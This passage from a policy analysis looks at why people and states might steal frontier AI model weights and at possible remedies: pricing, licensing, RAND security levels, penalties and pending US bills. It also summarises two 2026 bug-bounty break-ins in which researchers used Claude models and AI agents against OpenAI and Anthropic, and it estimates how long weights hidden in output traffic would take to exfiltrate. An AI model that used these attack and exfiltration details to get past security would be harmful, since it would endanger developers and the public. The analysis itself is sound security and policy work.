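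If AI works the same way, China has more to gain from a theft than a country far behind the frontier does, and a few excellent secrets may be worth more than a mass of material. But the spies collected know-how, which is more like the contents of Ding's documents than like model weights. The gain also built up over two decades, while a stolen model may be ahead of open models for only a few months. The study also can't distinguish thefts driven by denial from thefts driven by price. East Germany faced a Western embargo, but it was also short of Western currency, so it may have stolen some things it could legally have bought but couldn't afford.

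### Models that nobody can buy yet

A stolen model would keep its lead longer if the developer hadn't released it. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased internal models matter more to national security than public ones. A state could use a stolen internal model for hacking and weapons research, or to speed up its own AI development. It could also distil the model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would reduce the effect of American export controls.

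How much a model speeds up research depends on what holds the research back. Banerjee imagined an internal model that makes research five times as fast. If the model instead makes only the researchers' own work five times as fast, they still have to wait for experiments to run. If experiments originally take half of a project's time, the project shrinks to 60 per cent of its former length (0.5 + 0.5/5), so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If they take four fifths of the time, research goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

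Mahmood notes that research and experiments use the vast majority of the computing power at many frontier developers. Since China has far fewer chips, its researchers probably wait longer for results, and running a stolen model would occupy some of the chips they need. A stolen model might be more useful if it were good at choosing which experiments to skip. Outsiders can't tell how much of this applies to today's internal models.

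Cheap access would not reduce this kind of demand, even if the developer offered it, because a national AI programme that used an American company's model would reveal its research plans to its main rival.

### The cost of being caught

A state that steals weights risks retaliation as well as wasting an operation. Britain expelled 105 Soviet officials for spying in 1971, and France expelled 47 in 1983 after its KGB source revealed the scale of Soviet technology theft. Neither expulsion ended Soviet spying. After Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union was discovered, the US Congress banned imports from the company for three years, so the seller bore much of the punishment.

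Agreements between governments haven't worked much better. Lohn remembers the optimism in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not steal commercial secrets through hacking. He now sees little sign that the principle restrains China.

Still, AI is now so sensitive that small events can have large effects. According to Highload, the informal request in Singapore was enough to alarm the White House's National Security Council, just before a summit at which the two governments planned to discuss AI. Suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos contributed to an order that cut off everyone's access to the model. A proven theft of the weights could lead to tighter limits on chips, which China needs more than it needs any one model.

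The expected cost of being identified could easily be the largest part of *F*. If a state sees a 10 per cent chance that the United States will identify it, and expects the response to cost $1 billion in trade, the expected cost is $100 million, ten times the cost of the theft itself in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and a government that expects new restrictions whatever it does would put the extra cost much lower. Accusations can also harm the accuser, as China's threat of countermeasures over distillation suggests.

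The risk of discovery also gives a state reason to prefer secret uses of stolen weights to commercial ones. The developer can test a model that the state's companies sell around the world, but private use by an intelligence service is hard to detect. Fear of exposure therefore works against the race for global reach that Lohn believes China is running.

### Which parts of a state would give up the copy

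A ministry that wants help with translation and paperwork would probably choose a cheap service over stolen weights if it trusted the supplier and the supplier's country. Few governments would trust a rival that much. An ally might accept an on-premises licence, particularly if the developer's government promised not to interrupt it.

Control drives demand for stolen weights among hacking units, intelligence officers planning secret operations, and national AI programmes that want to build on the model. A hacking unit might gladly take a free account and use it until the developer closed it, as the group behind the Claude campaign did, but it would have no reason to delete its copy of the weights in return. The other two would also keep their copies.

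States that fail the test won't necessarily steal weights. A state that rejects monitored access can often get what it needs from open-weight models, and theft is attractive only if the American model is much better at something that matters to that state. China can narrow that gap by improving its own models. Russia depends more on models that Chinese companies choose to publish, and the rules that China's Commerce Ministry proposed in October could restrict the best of them. If Russia could no longer download those models, cheaper subscriptions to American ones would not replace them for Russian intelligence, and stolen weights would become more valuable to it.

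## Matching the remedy to the motive

Cheaper subscriptions would matter little to Russian intelligence, but they could win over a student who would otherwise look for a leaked copy. How much that helps a developer depends on how likely the student was to get the weights.

### Why the number of takers misleads

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people and organisations want a developer's weights. Price drives 95 of them, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the file in a given year. Control drives the other five, who are much more capable and have a 10 per cent chance each. The expected number of thefts is

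95 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.5 = 0.595.

If a price cut satisfied all 95, the expected number of thefts would fall by only 16 per cent, to 0.5, even though the developer would have removed 95 per cent of the takers.

Because one stolen copy can serve many users, the chance of at least one theft may matter more than the expected number of thefts. If the takers act independently, the price cut lowers that chance from 46 to 41 per cent. If one of the remaining five steals the file and posts it, anyone can download it, including people who could not have stolen it themselves.

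Other assumptions make the price cut look more useful.

| Situation | Price-driven takers | Control-driven takers | Expected thefts | Fall if price-driven takers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 at 0.1% | 5 at 10% | 0.595 | 16% |
| Better attack tools for amateurs | 95 at 0.5% | 5 at 10% | 0.975 | 49% |
| Ten times as many bargain hunters | 950 at 0.1% | 5 at 10% | 1.45 | 66% |
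| Much better protection against skilled attackers | 95 at 0.1% | 5 at 1% | 0.145 | 66% |
| More determined states | 95 at 0.1% | 5 at 50% | 2.595 | 4% |

Price cuts would prevent half the thefts if each bargain hunter's chance of success rose to about 0.53 per cent, or if there were 500 bargain hunters at the original 0.1 per cent. Price cuts also look important when protection against skilled attackers is much better, but that protection would already have reduced expected thefts by 76 per cent, and in practice it would probably stop most of the amateurs too.

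### Cheaper and wider access

Price cuts are an expensive way to prevent theft. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from its API and cuts prices by a fifth gives up $2 billion a year unless sales rise. In the original example, the cut would prevent 0.095 expected thefts a year, at a cost of about $21 billion per theft prevented. Developers cut prices anyway to compete with each other, so any protection from low prices is largely a by-product of competition.

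Selling in more countries would reduce denied demand. An engineering firm in Shanghai could stop using resellers, and a firm that expected its access to last would have less reason to want a copy of the weights as insurance. But governments impose some of the bans, so a developer can't lift them all itself. Selling more widely would also let rivals open accounts and create more opportunities for misuse and distillation.

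If Chinese laboratories could distil more from Claude, there would be less reason to steal its weights. These laboratories publish many of their models, so open models would catch up sooner and stolen weights would lose their value sooner. Anthropic is unlikely to count this as a success, since the threat of theft would fall only because its weights were worth less.

Restricting access to a model leaves fewer accounts that can be misused, but it can also create a reason to steal the weights, as Lohn argued about Mythos. In the earlier algebra, a taker who can subscribe prefers a stolen copy only if *K* > *C* − *p*. A taker who can't subscribe would otherwise go without the model, so he prefers the copy if *L* + *K* > *C*.

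Suppose a company with few scruples would gain $2 million a year more from a model than from an open one, and puts no value on control. Legal access costs $100,000 and a stolen copy $500,000. The company does $400,000 better by subscribing than by stealing while the model is on sale, but if the developer withdraws it, stealing leaves the company $1.5 million better off than using an open model.

Withholding a dangerous model may still be right. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could do more harm on general sale than in a guarded data centre, even if restricting it attracts thieves. But the developer then needs to guard it better than a model anyone can buy.

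### Selling control or giving it away

Vetted and on-premises access can satisfy lawful customers who want particular kinds of control. Vetted API access creates no new copies of the weights, but it gives approved customers help that criminals would also like, so the developer has to rely on its identity checks.

On-premises licences create new copies of the weights. Suppose a developer licenses 200 sites, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one site loses them is about 18 per cent. If the licences satisfied 20 companies that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the developer, the licences would remove a risk of only about 2 per cent.

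So on-premises licences could easily cause more thefts than they prevent, though the developer may want the revenue anyway. Hardware that loses the model when someone unplugs it, like the server Cirrascale sells, should reduce the risk at each site. But LLaMA and Mistral's model both leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders.

A developer could also publish its older models, which would give people a lawful way to run a model unobserved and modify it. This would reduce the incentive to steal the current model only if the older one is better than the open models already available. If open models are about four months behind the frontier, publishing a year-old model would do little to reduce that incentive. Publishing a three-month-old model could reduce it, but the developer would give up much of its lead, and anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

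The timing of a release is most difficult for hacking, where open models lag further behind, by four to eight months on the estimates given earlier. A six-month-old closed model might therefore still be better at hacking than any free one. Publishing it would reduce the incentive to steal it, but by giving everyone its hacking ability. RAND points out that protecting individual copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access.

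Users who distrust Chinese models might still choose an equally capable older American one because of its origin. Without it, some of them would have to choose between a model they distrust and a monitored account.

### Protection for each kind of attacker

Stronger security makes every thief less likely to succeed without changing what they want, so the developer doesn't have to know their motives. If better protection halved the control-driven takers' chance of success from 10 to 5 per cent in the original example, expected thefts would fall by 42 per cent. That is over two and a half times the reduction from satisfying every price-driven taker.

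RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them and defined a security level for each. A developer at a given level should probably be able to stop attacks in that category and below. The likely takers in the table are an interpretation, because RAND classified operations by capability rather than motive.

| RAND's category | Rough size of the operation | Likely takers | Matching security level |
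|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Most hobbyists | 1 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers and small-time criminals | 2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Ransomware gangs, employees, unscrupulous rivals | 3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | State intelligence services in their ordinary work | 4 |
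| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A few states, for their most important targets | 5 |

RAND developed the scheme partly by interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It describes the categories as points on a continuum, and its scores for what each kind of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion.

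A company can use the scheme to decide which thieves to defend against. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and hackers, but not sophisticated state operations that specifically targeted the company. That goal would include most thieves who want to save money and exclude those with the strongest reasons to want control.

Many protective measures work because people can use a model without being able to copy it. At level 3, RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let software send the model requests and get answers but not read the whole file. The file's size also slows theft. Suppose a developer has 10,000 of the chips assumed earlier, and a quarter of the tokens they process are output, at about four bytes each. The chips would together send customers 10 megabytes of text per second. A thief who hid a three-terabyte model in 1 per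 cent of that traffic would need 347 days to get it out, by which time open models would probably have caught up. If the thief could first compress the file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take 87 days, and the model might still be ahead.

An employee who could copy the file to a disk would avoid this delay, so limiting the number of people with access matters too. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number from 50 to ten would raise the chance that all of them stay honest from 36 to 82 per cent. But researchers who need the weights for their work then have to wait for permission or do without.

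For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and weights while a model is running, came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth. Nothing in the top ten involved cheaper or wider access. This is only weak evidence against cheaper access, because the participants were discussing security and some of the researchers work for companies that sell security.

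Competition discourages developers from paying for protection whose benefits go partly to the public. Lohn therefore proposed mandatory federal security standards for companies large enough to afford them, perhaps those with revenue of at least $500 million. He also suggested that Congress demand security assurances before it gives AI developers help such as loan guarantees or relief from regulation. A developer might meet such standards on paper without becoming much harder to steal from, so regulators would need to test its defences as well as read its policies.

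### What two break-ins reached

The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins of 2026 were both tests of a leading developer's defences. Hacktron's researchers worked under OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws and gives them legal protection. They started with a flaw in Discourse, the outside software behind OpenAI's public forum, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI's systems*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

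The researchers first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 meant for vetted security specialists to write code that exploited the flaw, but its attempts failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the researchers had a working attack. The attack gave them login tokens from the forum, some of which also opened OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one of these accounts they could reach an internal code repository that holds important software and algorithmic material but is not believed to hold weights. They said they stopped when they realised how sensitive the material might be. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems.

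This attack took under 72 hours and less than $3,000 worth of AI, which puts it near the bottom of RAND's scale. RAND's categories date from 2024, and better AI models may now let an attacker with a small budget do what used to require a bigger team. The second row of the expected-theft table covers that situation, in which price-driven takers matter more. But the Hacktron researchers were professionals, and a price-driven taker with the same models might not have known where to start.

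Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to get into Anthropic's systems and failed, then deployed AI agents that found a way in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers, but no source code or weights. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

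The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of failing to give the full account of its actions that the bounty programme requires. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so an alarming report promotes its business. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

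Both teams reached ordinary office systems or code, which suggests that developers guard their weights more carefully than the rest of the company. The tests don't show that the weights are safe, because neither team is known to have made a serious attempt to take them. The tests also provide no evidence about demand for stolen weights, because both teams had unrelated reasons to break in. Hacktron earned $6,500 for reporting flaws, and Cathedral got publicity.

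### Penalties and Congress

Penalties work best against users of stolen weights who have a business to lose. Suppose a company expects to save $4 million by using stolen weights and sees a 10 per cent chance that the developer will prove it. The theft stops being worthwhile if exposure would cost the company more than $40 million. The same threat may have little effect on a state or a gang beyond the reach of the courts.

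The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in April. Despite its name, it mostly concerns distillation. Its opening statement mentions weights, but it defines a "model extraction attack" in terms of unauthorised querying of a closed model to train or improve another one. Breaking into a data centre and copying the weights would not obviously fit that definition, though existing laws on hacking and trade secrets would apply.

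The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out such attacks, and the government would publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts a company's purchases of American technology, and the president could freeze their American assets. The bill also covers businesses that knowingly sell accounts to users in barred countries, so it could apply to the transfer stations.

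Huizenga cited Mythos when he argued for the bill, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. But Anthropic had already withheld that model from general customers, so a thief would have had to get into a partner's account or steal the weights. The bill would help only if the thief used the account to train another model.

IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls the bill a strong framework but recommends that it address the antitrust and privacy concerns that may stop AI companies from sharing information about attackers. The memo also recommends treating distillation attacks as trade secret theft, which would make further sanctions available. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill's aim but warns that it could discourage legitimate research.

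The Entity List may not deter the companies concerned. The US government put the Chinese developer Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, but American agencies named it in their distillation advisory in September 2026. If the agencies are right, either the listing didn't deter Z.ai or the company thought it had little left to lose. Companies not yet on the list may be more cautious. IAPS also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite export controls, so a listed company might still get the hardware it needs.

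The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the theft act by 43 votes to 0 in April, and Huizenga later offered it as an amendment to a larger bill. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills on chip exports in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The theft act was not among them, and there was no sign by then that it had become law. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

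Other bills had made less visible progress. In August, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) announced a bipartisan Senate bill against distillation, which went to the banking committee. In October, a bipartisan group proposed federal guidance on the same problem (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The chip bills might have mixed effects on theft. A country with fewer chips would find stolen weights harder to run but more valuable, because training its own model would take many more chips than running a stolen one.

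Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked more directly about weights in letters to nine AI companies in April, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces the standard letter. The senators asked whether each company believes it can protect its weights from China, how many people have privileged access to them, and whether the company would tell the government about a theft. They wanted answers by 26 May. It isn't clear whether any company replied or whether the public would see any replies.

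Honest answers to the senators' letter would help outsiders estimate how easily someone could steal the weights, but not how many people want to. The senators also ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs, because they fear that Beijing will pressure those employees or their families. A company that relied on that number could easily overlook an employee of another nationality who was angry, in debt or working for a different country.

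### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can fail because it doesn't reach the people it was meant for, or because it reaches them and they still want the weights. The table lists what each remedy could achieve and what would suggest it wasn't working.

| Remedy | Whom it could win over or stop | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Price-driven takers | Lost revenue | Buyers stay with unofficial sellers even when official access costs about the same |
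| Wider regional sales | Ordinary businesses with denied demand | More misuse and distillation to detect | New customers keep using resellers, or distillation increases |
| Vetted access | Security professionals who need fewer refusals | Identity checks and some misuse by approved users | Approved accounts attack systems without permission |
| On-premises access | Lawful customers who need privacy or offline use | More copies to protect | Weights turn up outside a licensed site |
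| Open release of older models | People who want control and can accept an older model | Irreversible loss of control over that model | Users keep hijacking accounts to reach newer models |
| Stronger security | Thieves of every kind, up to a given level of ability | Money and slower research | Testers or thieves reach the weights |
| Penalties | Companies with assets or trade to lose | Investigation and possible retaliation | Companies continue after the government has named them |

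Most of these signs depend on somebody noticing them. A failed price cut will show up in unofficial sales within months, but a state could breach a developer's security and leave no sign for years, so regular security tests by skilled outsiders are more useful than waiting for a stolen copy to appear.

### Misreading the evidence

A developer that treats fraudulent accounts as evidence of demand for weights can choose the wrong remedy. Anthropic's accusations in February and June involved about 49,000 such accounts, but it attributed them to three laboratories and to operators affiliated with one other company, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of potential thieves. Those four groups might want the weights for training, while the bargain hunters who use the same resellers mostly want cheap answers.

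Being able to steal weights also doesn't establish a motive for stealing them. TechRadar reported that after Cathedral's break-in, a senior Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" could do it, the Chinese might not be far behind. That may well be true, but it is a claim about China's ability. Similarly, the fact that hobbyists have never stolen weights doesn't mean they don't want them.

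Officials and developers may also assume that rivals share their goals. Lohn warned Americans not to project their fixation on having the best model onto China, which he thinks cares more about how widely people use its models. If he is right, China's companies might get most of what they need from distillation, and better detection would help more than a price cut. But a rival's aims can change. Six months after Lohn testified, China's Commerce Ministry proposed rules that could restrict the deployment of "world-leading" Chinese models abroad. Such restrictions would be hard to explain if China cared only about reach, and they may mean that it has started to care more about who has the best model.
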